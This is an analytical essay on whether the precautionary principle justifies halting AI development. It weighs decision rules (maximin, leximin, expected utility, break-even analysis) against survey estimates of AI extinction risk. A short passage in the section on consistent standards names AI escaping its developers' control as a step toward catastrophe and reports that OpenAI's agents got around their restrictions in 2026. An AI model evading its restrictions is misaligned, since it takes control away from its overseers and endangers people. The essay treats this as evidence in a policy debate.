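| Steel's version | Harm and knowledge conditions chosen for the case | The cheapest precaution that passes the consistency test | Halt rather than ban, or testing if that is enough |
| Ruin principle | Suspected risk of global, irreversible ruin | No action without near-certainty of safety | Halt until developers prove safety |

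### Peterson's proof

Some critics think it pointless to look for the best version. The philosopher Martin Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, claimed that no version can reasonably guide decisions that may have fatal outcomes, because any version conflicts with other requirements of rational choice. He means by a *fatal* outcome one that is bad enough to call for precaution, whatever the cut-off. Peterson (2007), in *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making*, restates his four conditions in plain terms:

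1. *Dominance.* If one act turns out at least as well as another in every state, and better in some state, the chooser prefers it.
2. *Total order.* She can compare any two acts, and her preferences are transitive.
3. *Archimedes.* If a worse non-fatal outcome becomes more likely relative to a better one, some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.
4. *Precaution.* If one act is more likely than another to end in an equally bad fatal outcome, she prefers the safer act.

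Peterson intends the precaution condition to be so weak that every supporter of a precautionary principle must accept it. In its most careful form, it applies only when both fatal outcomes have a non-negligible probability and one act is *sufficiently* more likely than the other to be fatal.

Two plans for developing AI show where the conflict arises. Peterson uses only rough comparisons such as "more likely", but numbers make the step easier to follow.

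| Plan | AI goes well (100) | No advanced AI (60) | Extinction (0) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 80% | 10% | 10% | 86 |
| Careful | 72.5% | 22.5% | 5% | 86 |

Moving some of the fast plan's probability from the best outcome to the middling one makes the plan worse. Under the Archimedes condition, some cut in the chance of extinction exactly compensates for this, and here the cut is from 10% to 5%. A chooser who accepts the condition and values the outcomes as the table does is therefore indifferent between the fast plan and the careful plan. But extinction is twice as likely under the fast plan. If that difference is large enough to count, the precaution condition requires her to prefer the careful plan, which contradicts her indifference.

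The conditions cannot all hold, but logic alone does not determine which one to reject. Peterson rejects precaution because he regards the other three as fundamental to rational choice.

### Replies to the proof

Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, would give up the Archimedes condition rather than dominance or total order. He argues that the other two are standard in decision theory, while Peterson introduced Archimedes for this proof. The condition assumes that enough benefit can always make up for some extra chance of a fatal outcome. Supporters of precaution deny this because they think fatal outcomes differ in kind from others. Boyer-Kassem adds that people often cannot weigh outcomes on one scale, and that it may be unfair to balance an economic gain in one place against deaths in another.

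Anyone who accepts the numbers in the running example cannot give this reply. Those scores come from comparisons with gambles on extinction, so the chooser has already put extinction on the same scale as everything else. A supporter of maximin only has to rank the outcomes from best to worst, and she can refuse to say how much worse extinction is than the others.

Boyer-Kassem also criticizes the precaution condition, which in Peterson's formal version compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. He imagines a leaking nuclear plant and two ways to repair it. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the first method has a single scenario in which the repair team dies, with a probability of 10%. The second has ten such scenarios with a probability of 4% each, or 40% in all. Peterson's condition compares 10% with 4% and favors the second method, although it is four times as deadly.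 Merging the ten scenarios into one reverses the result. In the same way, an assessor who split AI catastrophe into many small routes could make reckless development look safe.

His remaining objection is that Peterson's proof requires a list of possible outcomes, whereas many authors think precaution matters most when people can't draw one up. For example, nobody had considered that the chemicals used in refrigerators might destroy the ozone layer. The objection is fair, but it does little to support maximin, which also needs a list. Peterson replied, and Boyer-Kassem (2017) maintained his objections in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*.

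The philosopher Rush Stewart (2025) takes up the dispute in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, giving slowing AI research as one example of a decision whose long-term consequences are extremely hard to estimate. He proves similar results from weaker assumptions. He allows for *deep uncertainty*, in which a chooser may be unable to say which of two events is more likely, and *incommensurability*, in which she cannot compare the value of two outcomes. She doesn't have to rank all her options, only pick out the acceptable ones from any set.

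Stewart replaces Archimedes with the assumption that, in at least one pair of options, the option sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe is still acceptable. Both options in the pair have the same possible outcomes, only one of which is a catastrophe. His version of the precaution condition rules out every such option, so it directly conflicts with this assumption. It also counts all the scenarios that lead to the catastrophe together, which avoids the problem with the leaking plant.

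The theorem comes close to restating the disagreement, but a supporter of precaution can deny very little of it. She must hold that no gain, however large, can justify a sufficiently higher chance of catastrophe. Suppose one plan has a 10% chance of extinction and otherwise leads to AI going well, while another has a 5% chance of extinction and otherwise leads to a world without advanced AI. On the scores in the table, the first has an expected utility of 90 and the second 57. She must turn down the first, even if AI would end all disease.

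Stewart directs another theorem against rules based only on the total chance of catastrophe. Suppose two plans each have a 10% chance of AI catastrophe, but one is likely to cause extinction if it goes wrong, while the other is likely to leave people alive but permanently out of control. Such a rule excludes neither plan. If extinction is worse, though, a chooser should surely prefer the plan that makes it less likely. Stewart grants that supporters of precaution might let other considerations decide in a case like this, so they can easily repair their rule.

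Neither theorem applies to Gardiner's core principle in the running example. The precaution condition compares options that could both end in catastrophe, and the table stipulates that the halt could not. Maximin also fails to satisfy the condition, because if the fast and careful plans could both cause extinction, it ranks them equally even if one is more likely to do so. Peterson is therefore wrong that every version of the precautionary principle implies his condition. But maximin avoids the condition only by ignoring how likely extinction is, which is what its opponents object to.

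Peterson thinks people should apply precaution to their beliefs about a danger and then decide in the ordinary way. He describes a 2006 drug trial in London that left six healthy volunteers critically ill after they received the drug at almost the same time. A ban on anything whose dangers are uncertain would have prevented the trial, along with most others. But if the researchers had assumed that the drug was dangerous, they would have had reason to give it to one volunteer at a time. He thinks risk assessors should prefer a false alarm to a missed danger, because a false alarm is seldom disastrous.

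An assessor who followed this advice and thought p lay between 10% and 20% might report 20%, and an expected-utility chooser would then halt. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites some critics who warn that giving extra weight to bad news will distort people's picture of the world. A common reply is that regulators, unlike scientists, are mainly trying to prevent harm. That may justify leaning towards caution, but an assessor who does so should publish the range as well as the figure, or legislators may add a second margin of safety without knowing about the first.

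### Whether precaution has a core

The philosopher Mariam Thalos (2009) objects to Gardiner on different grounds in *There is no core to precaution*. Gardiner claims that his principle matches our intuitions about central cases, but Thalos argues that a handful of practices from navigation match them better. Each practice suits a different stage of a dilemma, from meeting it to resolving it, and she sees no way to rank them as weaker or stronger. If she is right, no single formula captures precaution.

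Her picture suits the day-to-day work of AI safety, where a developer might release a model slowly, watch how people use it and keep the means to shut it down. These are different kinds of caution, and maximin explains none of them very well. But a legislature deciding whether to halt AI development needs a rule only for that decision, and Gardiner's principle can be a good one even if it is not the core of precaution.

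### Versions precise enough for AI

A version of the precautionary principle is precise enough to apply to AI if two people who agreed on the facts, and on how good or bad the outcomes were, would reach the same verdict by applying it. Rio and Wingspread fail this test because a developer who proceeds and a state that halts development can both claim to follow either one. Sunstein's principle passes once officials have chosen its strength, but that choice largely determines the verdict.

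The ruin principle has a clear trigger and a clear remedy, but it doesn't put a number on near-certainty. If the standard is so high that no developer could ever meet it, the conditional halt becomes a permanent ban, and its value in the safe state falls from 90 to 60. A legislature that adopted the principle would have to say what evidence of safety it would accept, or the halt would in effect be a ban.

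Gardiner's core principle is the most usable for deciding whether to halt. Applying it still takes judgment, since people can disagree about how much gain counts as little, but they can investigate and argue about each condition separately. Because the principle applies only when every condition is met, its supporters can't use it for every frightening story about AI. Steel's tests are a better guide to the form a halt should take. A legislature can ask whether the argument for each proposal also counts against it, and whether a cheaper measure would do. Steel's version does not settle whether a threat of extinction calls for a halt or for strict testing, because it leaves the harm and knowledge conditions for its users to specify.

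## Deciding which catastrophes count

Gardiner's core principle and maximin both require a list of the ways things could turn out. The running example lists only two, and the halt avoids extinction in both. But someone has to draw up the list, and adding one more disaster, however unlikely, can change which option has the best worst outcome.

### Precautions that might end in catastrophe

Under the catastrophe principle, the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to require a remedy. Neil Manson objects that the principle also forbids the remedy, because any remedy could itself lead to catastrophe in the long run. Turner and Hartzell explain that this objection parallels a standard reply to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in the Christian God because unbelief might bring eternal punishment. Critics answer that, for all anyone knows, God rewards people who believe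 only what the evidence supports and punishes those who believe in order to be safe. If a mere possibility decides the matter, belief is as dangerous as unbelief.

Bostrom drew a more absurd conclusion from maximin. He remarked that the rule, taken literally, implies that we should all start "partying as if there were no tomorrow". Humanity might die out soon whatever anyone does, so early extinction is the worst outcome of every policy, and maximin favors the policy that gives people the most enjoyment before extinction.

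The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives an example, reproduced in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which a lake is dying and people can either add iron acetate to it or do nothing. Some scientists think the iron will save the lake, some think the lake will recover by itself, and some think it will die either way. The iron would also harm animals that drink the water. Hansson scores the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5. The worst outcome of doing nothing scores −12, while the worst outcome of adding iron scores −17, because it includes both harms.

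Maximin therefore favors doing nothing. If nobody held the third opinion, the worst result of adding iron would be −5, and maximin would favor adding it. So the decision depends entirely on the one scenario in which the iron can't help. This is an odd way to decide how to look after a lake, but Hansson accepts it because he thinks taking precautions means avoiding the worst case.

A fatalist could similarly argue that if AI will destroy humanity whatever governments do, a halt only makes the remaining years poorer. This argument fails under leximin if those years would be equally good under every option. Each option in the running example then gains one more outcome of 0, so proceeding has two and the halt has one, and leximin still picks the halt. But if AI made the last years even slightly more comfortable, the worst outcome of proceeding would be slightly better than the worst outcome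 of halting, and both maximin and leximin would favor proceeding.

### A third state in the running example

A catastrophe that only one of the options would prevent is a more serious problem. Suppose there is a third state in which something unrelated to AI will kill everyone unless advanced AI stops it. Proceeding scores 90 in this state rather than 100, because the disaster does some damage before AI stops it. The conditional halt and the permanent ban both score 0. The expected-utility column uses probabilities of 78%, 20% and 2% for the three states.

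| Option | Safe (78%) | Unsafe (20%) | Separate catastrophe (2%) | Worst outcome | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 79.8 |
| Conditional halt | 90 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 82.2 |
| Permanent ban | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 58.8 |

All three options now have a worst outcome of 0, so maximin ranks them equally. Leximin then compares the second-worst outcomes, which are 90 for proceeding and 60 for both the halt and the ban, and ranks proceeding first. It would do the same if the separate catastrophe had a one-in-a-billion chance of happening.

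Expected utility barely registers the change. The halt is still ahead, by 82.2 to 79.8. If q is the probability of the separate catastrophe, the halt has the higher expected utility when

70p > 10 + 80q.

If p is 20%, proceeding is the better choice only when q exceeds 5%. Someone who uses probabilities can therefore include a remote disaster on the list and lose little by doing so.

Leximin's new verdict is fragile too. Someone who wanted a halt could reverse it without new evidence by dividing the unsafe state into one where AI escapes from its developers and one where an army loses control of it in a war. Proceeding then has two outcomes of 0 and the halt has one, so leximin favors the halt. An opponent could reverse the verdict again by dividing the separate catastrophe into a natural pandemic and an engineered one. Maximin avoids this problem because counting a disaster twice doesn't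 change the worst outcome, but here it ranks the two options equally.

The list need not stop at extinction, because some outcomes, such as suffering on a vast scale that nobody can end, may be worse.

### Restricting the list to realistic threats

Turner and Hartzell think Manson's objection works because he uses the weakest possible knowledge condition. A stricter condition would require some preliminary evidence that the activity will cause the harm and some reason to think the harm would be serious. This would exclude the equivalent of a god who punishes the cautious, but nobody can say exactly how much evidence is enough.

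Gardiner sets such a standard by requiring the threat to be realistic. Sunstein finds this puzzling because the principle is for people who lack reliable probabilities, yet anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already given it a very low probability. He concludes that Gardiner must have in mind cases where people know the chance is trivial.

That reading makes the requirement consistent with Rawls's condition on probabilities, because a person can know that a probability is above or below some small number without knowing what it is. Suppose officials ignore any catastrophe with less than one chance in a thousand. If they judge that AI catastrophe is more likely than that, they still don't know whether p is above 1/7, so they can't use expected utility to decide about a halt. But they have conceded that rough probabilities are good enough to draw up the list, and their opponents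 can fairly ask why rough probabilities aren't good enough to make the choice.

The philosopher David Resnik tries to avoid probabilities. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he would have people take reasonable measures against threats that are plausible and serious. A threat is plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, judged by criteria such as coherence, precedent and explanatory power. On this account, people can find a threat plausible and also think it almost impossible. That avoids Sunstein's puzzle, but it does not help leximin, because if the separate catastrophe has a coherent mechanism and almost no chance of happening, it stays on the list and gets as much weight as every other state.

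Any cut-off also makes small differences in the evidence matter far too much. Leximin picks the halt if the separate catastrophe falls just below the cut-off, and proceeding if it falls just above.

Judgments about what is realistic also go out of date. Sunstein notes that Gardiner applied his principle to genetically modified crops and that Jon Elster made a similar argument about nuclear power, and he says both examples now look badly dated. Officials who act on a list of threats should therefore expect to revise it, which is a reason to prefer a reversible halt to an irreversible ban.

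### The same standard for both sides

A standard of evidence is useful only if people apply it to every catastrophe on the list. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that people should pay more heed to prophecies of doom than to prophecies of bliss, though Turner and Hartzell complain that he didn't say how much more. With AI, there are prophecies of doom on both sides, because AI might cause some catastrophes and prevent others. Someone who accepts a theoretical argument that AI could kill everyone, but demands hard data about disasters that AI might prevent, has settled the question in advance, as has someone who does the reverse. Resnik counts consistency among the marks of a reasonable precaution, and each side can expect at least that from the other.

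The most obvious candidate for the third state is a pandemic that AI could have stopped. Porter and Gibbons count engineered pandemics among the well-established threats to humanity's survival, so the danger is realistic. But the pandemic would also have to strike while the halt is in force and kill everyone, and it would have to be one that a more capable AI could contain but ordinary medicine and existing AI systems could not. Such an AI might also help someone make the pathogen, in which case proceeding would be the dangerous option.

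The case for AI catastrophe is also a chain of steps. Developers have to build a system that can overpower humanity, it has to escape their control, and it has to do irreparable harm. Nobody has seen the last step, but there is some evidence for an early one, because OpenAI's agents got around their restrictions in July 2026. Those who want the pandemic on the list should have to support the weak step in their own chain, that only a more capable AI could save us, with evidence about as good, rather than general optimism about AI and medicine.

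To undermine the maximin case for a halt, the pandemic would also have to be as bad as extinction. Suppose it killed billions of people but humanity recovered, and halting scored 30 in that state. The worst outcome of halting would be 30 and the worst outcome of proceeding would still be 0, so maximin would favor a halt. Most imaginable pandemics are like this. They are a reason against a halt when someone weighs the harms of each option, but they don't undermine the maximin case for one.

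A rival who builds first, as Amodei fears authoritarian states might, is a stronger candidate, because rivals already exist. Suppose one country halts and another does not. If building is safe, the country that halted may end up permanently under the other's power, which its government might score at 20. If building is unsafe, the rival's system kills everyone, scoring 0. Proceeding still scores 100 if building is safe and 0 if it is not. The worst outcomes are equal, so leximin compares the better ones, 100 and 20, and favors proceeding.

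No fair standard of evidence would remove this state from the list. A supporter of a halt would instead have to propose one that binds the rivals too, and whether it would hold is a matter of policy. If it did, the rivals would never build, and the government would face the original table again.

### States with degrees of membership

In classical decision theory, a state is either on the list or off it. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2026) propose a gradual alternative in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*. Each state gets a *degree of membership* between 0 and 1, where 0 means that the state is impossible. The idea comes from fuzzy set theory, a branch of mathematics in which something can belong partly to a set. Unlike probabilities, degrees of membership need not add up to 1. If officials come to take AI catastrophe more seriously, they can raise its degree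 of membership without changing the pandemic's, whereas raising its probability would force them to lower another state's.

Dominitz and Manski multiply each score by the membership of its state and then apply the usual decision rules to the results. They want a rule to meet three requirements:

1. It never ranks an option below one that is worse in some possible states and better in none.
2. It ignores scores in states with a membership of 0.
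3. If it picks the option that would be best in a certain state, it still does so when that state's membership rises.

Expected utility and *minimax regret* pass in this form, but maximin often fails. Minimax regret picks the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best available choice.

In the running example, extinction scores 0 and everything better scores more, so multiplying by a small membership lowers a good outcome's score towards that of extinction. In a state with a membership of 0, every option scores 0, the same as extinction. Discounting the separate catastrophe doesn't break the tie, because 0 multiplied by any membership is still 0.

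The trouble comes from where the scale puts its zero. Subtracting 100 from every score leaves the chooser's preferences unchanged but makes AI that goes well worth 0 and extinction worth −100. Suppose the safe state has a membership of 1, the unsafe state 0.8 and the separate catastrophe 0.1. Multiplying each score by its state's membership gives 0, −80 and −1 for proceeding, and −10, −32 and −10 for the conditional halt. The worst results are −80 and −32, so maximin picks the halt. Swapping the memberships of the two disasters changes the worst results to −10 for proceeding and −80 for the halt, so maximin picks proceeding. The rule therefore tends to guard against whichever catastrophe is more credible, which is what people wanted from the realism requirement.

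Dominitz and Manski claim that weighted maximin can break the third requirement even when every score is negative, but the inequalities in their example can't all be true, because they require a negative score to rise when its weight increases. A better objection is that the rule's choice still depends on where zero is set. Suppose the unsafe state has a membership of 0.5 and the separate catastrophe 0.4. If AI going well scores 0 and extinction −100, the worst weighted scores are −50 for proceeding and −40 for the halt, so the rule chooses the halt. If AI going well scores −100 and extinction −200, the worst scores are −100 for proceeding and −110 for the halt, so the rule chooses proceeding. A legislature would need a reason to prefer one zero point to the other.

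Dominitz and Manski also allow for a "residual state", one that nobody has thought of. Since nobody can say what each option would score there, they propose setting limits on how much better or worse one option could do than another. Suppose p is 10%, so that proceeding scores 90 and the halt scores 87 on the states in the original table. If the residual state has a membership of 0.1 and the halt would do at least 40 points better there, the halt gains at least 4 points and overtakes proceeding. If the halt might do anything from 40 points better to 40 points worse, the method cannot rank the two options.

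This makes one argument for precaution fairly exact. Dominitz and Manski take the argument from the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, who argued in 2013 that if most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of known risks will make the less familiar option look better than it is. For AI, proceeding looks like the less familiar option. But a halt would also bring surprises, and new technologies sometimes bring pleasant ones, so an opponent can reject the premise without a mistake in reasoning. Nobody yet knows whether officials could use degrees of membership in practice. Dominitz and Manski plan to find out by asking decision makers to supply them.

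### Many hazards and one budget

Even if every threat on the list is realistic, there may be too many to eliminate. Sunstein imagines a society that faces 10, 20 or 1,000 potentially catastrophic hazards and has no probabilities for any of them. It faces the same number of hazards that are bad or extremely bad but never catastrophic, and it knows that these have probabilities of between 1% and 90%. It can eliminate any hazard at a high cost. Sunstein thinks that under maximin, this society would have to spend a great deal on each potential catastrophe. After paying to eliminate even one, it might have nothing left for an extremely bad hazard with a 90% chance of happening, and it could end up in poverty.

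Read literally, maximin assigns no value to eliminating 19 of 20 possible causes of extinction, because the twentieth remains and the worst outcome is unchanged. It favors spending on prevention only if the society can afford to deal with every hazard. Otherwise it leads back to Bostrom's conclusion that we should party as if there were no tomorrow. Under expected utility, each reduction in the danger counts as a gain.

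Turner and Hartzell raise a related problem, which they call precautionary excess. Most versions of the principle put no upper limit on precaution, and people can nearly always imagine one more measure that would make a harm a little less likely. Requiring measures to be cost-effective could set a limit, but judging cost-effectiveness also takes an understanding of causes.

Gardiner's principle works better because it includes Rawls's condition on gains, but this helps only if people apply the condition to all their precautions together. A society that gave up 10 points for each of four hazards, judging each sacrifice small by itself, would fall from 100 to 60 if the losses simply added up. Taleb and his co-authors warn that small risks accumulate into ruin, and small sacrifices accumulate in the same way.

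Unlike most of Sunstein's precautions, halting AI development would mainly mean giving up benefits, not taking money from other programs. It might even free money and talent to prepare for pandemics. But it would also deny the world a tool it could use against the remaining hazards, so officials who list those hazards should ask whether more capable AI would make each one better or worse.

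## Testing the first condition: how unreliable the probabilities of AI catastrophe are

After officials decide which catastrophes to take seriously, they still have to ask how much is known about the probabilities. People have given many estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe, and whether Rawls's condition on probabilities is met depends on how reliable those estimates are. In the running example, they only have to be reliable enough to show whether p is above or below 1/7, or about 14%.

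### Estimates from researchers and the public

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In its best-known question, the group asks how likely it is that future progress in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

The fourth survey came out in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues, and analyzed 1,580 responses. The median answer to the question was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI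 companies, which now publish less at these venues.

The previous survey, in 2023, covered 2,778 researchers (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Among the 1,321 who received the same wording, the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

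In both surveys the median is below 1/7 and the mean is above it, so a legislator who wants a single figure for p has to choose between them. A good argument for the mean is that if she thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right, her own probability should be the mean of theirs. But a minority of very high answers pulls the mean up, and she may doubt that someone who says 90% has better grounds than someone who says 1%. Still, she can't dismiss the high answers as thoughtless, because AI Impacts reports in its methods *FAQ* that researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher figures than those who had not.

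Individual researchers usually give figures for a shorter period. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on aligning AI with human values, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Hinton's range of 10–20% was for the next 30 years, according to The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*. He has since told the BBC that 10% within a decade is "not an unreasonable estimate". If the risk stayed constant, 10% per decade would come to about 27% over 30 years, well above his earlier range. But International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* also quotes him saying "nobody knows how to estimate it".

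Some recent warnings include no probability. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, won't give a percentage because he thinks that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, everyone will die.

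Surveys of the public are harder to compare with 1/7. In October 2025 the polling company YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). These answers are hard to convert into probabilities because people might disagree about whether a 20% chance is "somewhat likely". The audience at a Harvard event gave answers in percentage bands, with a mean of 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap between this figure and the researchers' partly to people having chosen to attend.

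Two other surveys from 2026 cover different questions. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated a 21.5% chance that AI with dangerous capabilities would cause catastrophic harm within five years. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* describes the threshold for such harm as mass casualties or losses above $100 billion, which is far short of extinction. The news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers in October whether self-improving AI might pose a major risk to humanity within five years. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4% found this very plausible and 7.8% not at all plausible. On Resnik's account of plausibility, a person can find the danger very plausible and still think it very unlikely.

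### The effect of wording

AI Impacts checks for effects of wording by giving different versions of its question to random groups. One version adds a limit of 100 years, and another asks only about catastrophes caused by people's inability to control AI. In 2023 the median was 5% for both the general question and the version with the time limit, but 10% for the version about control. These medians are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Depending on the version, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a probability above 10%, according to the popular-science site IFLScience.

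Ezra Karger and colleagues found a much larger difference in 2023. They gave some respondents examples of unlikely events, such as the one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". These respondents' estimates of the probability of extinction were nearly a million times lower than the others'. A drop of that size would turn 10% into about one in ten million.

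AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents meant such tiny numbers, because people who think a risk is minute but feel they should enter a whole percentage would type 0 or 1, not 5. It also notes that nobody seems to have repeated the result, and that the lower answers may be no more reliable than the higher ones. These replies are fair and make it unlikely that 5% is just a slip. But they don't show which form of the question brings out what people really believe, or whether people have a settled belief at all.

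Even a perfectly stable answer to the survey question would not quite be p, the probability in the running example that building now is unsafe. A researcher who expects governments to restrain AI might give a low answer for that reason, and would give a higher one if she assumed developers would go ahead. The Harvard organizers added the word "unimpeded" to their question, which may bring the answers closer to p.

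The survey question also combines extinction with disempowerment. AI Impacts concedes that it can't tell how much of the probability respondents place on extinction alone, and it has some evidence that the share is low. If most of the danger is a future in which people survive but never regain control, a chooser might score the unsafe outcome at 20 instead of 0. A halt in the unsafe state would then improve the outcome by 40 points instead of 60, and the switching probability would rise from 1/7 (about 14%) to 10/50 (20%). The researchers' mean of 18.3% is above the old switching probability but below the new one.

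According to The Indian Express, Anthropic rates the risk that its models will go out of control as "low", up from "very low". This need not conflict with Hubinger's figure, because the company was assessing its own models and Hubinger was estimating what AI might do over the next ten years.

### What the estimates rest on

An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from how often similar houses have burned down. Statisticians call such a group of similar cases a *reference class*, and AI catastrophe has no obvious one. If AI belongs with other new technologies, the chance looks close to zero because none of them has wiped out humanity, though nobody would be alive to observe it if one had. If AI belongs with the arrival of a more capable species among less capable ones, the chance looks much higher. Hinton told the BBC that people have never before created beings that may soon be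 smarter than they are.

Sunstein lists three reasons why a probability may be unavailable. The event may be new or unrepeatable, the parts of a system may interact in ways nobody can predict, or too many factors may affect the result. All three seem to apply to advanced AI. He doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing among 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% as the probability of horrific harm from AI within 50 years.

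Keynes wrote that people cope in such cases by assuming that the future will resemble the past, that current prices and opinions are correct, and that the majority's judgment is better than their own. He thought all three habits were "liable to collapse". A legislator who adopts the median of a survey is relying on the third.

When many people guess independently, their errors tend to cancel out, which is why AI Impacts notes that individual researchers must be fairly inaccurate but the group might not be. But AI researchers read the same papers and hear one another's figures, so their guesses are not fully independent. Kauk's study shows an extreme form of this problem in language models, the systems behind chatbots. He put the AI Impacts question to 241 of them and found a median answer of 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models agree far more closely than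 researchers do, but Kauk thinks they are probably repeating published estimates. A legislator who consulted five chatbots could wrongly conclude that people agree on the risk.

Discussion hasn't produced a consensus either. Kauk cites a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which the estimates of subject experts and *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records on shorter-range questions, differed by a factor of about ten. The institute designed the tournament so that participants would try to persuade one another, so a lack of debate probably doesn't explain the gap. Strong evidence would normally bring informed people closer to agreement. When they stay this far apart, differences in their general outlook probably explain much of the disagreement.

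Knowing how well the same people predict other things about AI would help us judge their probabilities of catastrophe. AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2016 researchers thought there was an even chance of this by 2061. The date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the newest one. A good forecaster should expect to move her estimates later about as often as earlier, because if she knew the direction of the next revision she could make it now. Three revisions in the same direction are weak evidence that the earlier forecasts were too late, although nobody can check them yet.

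The same researchers also gave inconsistent forecasts. Those whom AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be automated gave 2098, 56 years after the date for every task. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts can't fully explain the gap. In the 2023 survey the gap was even larger, at more than 69 years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

None of this shows that the estimates of catastrophe are too high or too low. Faster progress may leave less time to make AI safe, but forecasters who are wrong about the timing of progress may still be right about the dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute now asks experts, experienced forecasters and the public for specific predictions about AI and measures their accuracy over time. In late spring 2026, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, it also asked them about an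 AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity. Scores on short-range questions will eventually show whose judgment about AI is better in general, but they can't directly test a prediction of extinction, because no one would survive to record that it had come true.

### The dispute over whether uncertainty exists

Friedman and Savage would say that a legislator's choices reveal a probability even if the surveys are unreliable. Suppose a worried researcher accepts $100 today and promises to pay back $110 in ten years if humanity is still around. Leaving interest aside, she breaks even if she thinks the chance of extinction by then is about 9%, because a 91% chance of paying $110 has an expected cost of about $100. Similarly, a government that accepts the scores in the running example and lets companies build is acting as if p were below 1/7.

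Elster replies, as with Norway in the year 3000, that such a number is not necessarily worth acting on. Sunstein illustrates the point with an urn of 250 balls, some blue and some green, in unknown proportions. You receive $1,000 if you draw a blue ball and pay $1,000 if you draw a green one. Whether you agree to draw may show how you feel about gambling, but it does not show how many of the balls are blue. Harsanyi would treat the unknown possibilities as equally likely, but Sunstein considers this essentially arbitrary.

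AI raises two further difficulties for Friedman's side. First, an observer can infer a probability from a choice only if he knows what rule the chooser is following. A minister who follows leximin would halt even if she thought p was 0.1%, and an observer who took her for an expected-utility maximizer would conclude that she thought p was above 1/7. Savage's theory avoids this difficulty by starting from many choices that are consistent with one another. Second, people seem to lack that consistency here. If their answers can fall by a factor of nearly a million when the form of the question changes, it is doubtful that they have a single probability of extinction even by Savage's standards.

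Friedman's side is right, though, that a legislature can't avoid acting, since doing nothing lets companies proceed, and that every policy fits some values of p better than others. AI Impacts defends its surveys on similar grounds, arguing that policy decisions are bets on the future and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. That is a good reason to consult the estimates, but a weaker reason to let the difference between 12% and 16% decide whether the world builds more advanced AI. AI Impacts itself recommends treating its figures as rough and investigating further rather than acting on the exact numbers.

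### Break-even analysis

Sunstein notes that regulators can sometimes make a decision with only a range of possible benefits. If a regulation would cost $100 million and bring benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion, it is worth adopting even if nobody can say where in that range the benefits are likely to fall, because the smallest benefit exceeds the cost. Similarly, banning a technology would be a mistake if it imposes costs of $500 million and brings benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion. Regulators call this *break-even analysis*. They work out how large the benefit has to be to justify the cost, then check whether the whole range is on one side of that number.

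In the running example, the break-even probability is 1/7. If p were known to lie between 20% and 60%, the halt would have the higher expected utility throughout the range, by 84 to 80 at 20% and by 72 to 40 at 60%. If p were known to lie between 0.1% and 5%, proceeding would be better throughout. In either case, officials would not need to know where p lies within the range to choose the better option.

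The actual estimates do not fall on one side.

| Estimate used as p | p | Proceed | Conditional halt | Higher expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' median, 2023 survey | 5% | 95 | 88.5 | Proceed |
| Researchers' median, newest survey | 10% | 90 | 87 | Proceed |
| Researchers' mean, 2023 survey | 16.2% | 83.8 | 85.1 | Halt |
| Researchers' mean, newest survey | 18.3% | 81.7 | 84.5 | Halt |
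| Harvard audience's mean | 50.5% | 49.5 | 74.9 | Halt |

Using only the medians or only the means would narrow the range and give a clear answer either way, but the policy would then depend on which average was chosen, and the disagreement over p would become a disagreement about statistics. Other decision rules are designed for ranges that cross a threshold, and some of them give weight to both ends.

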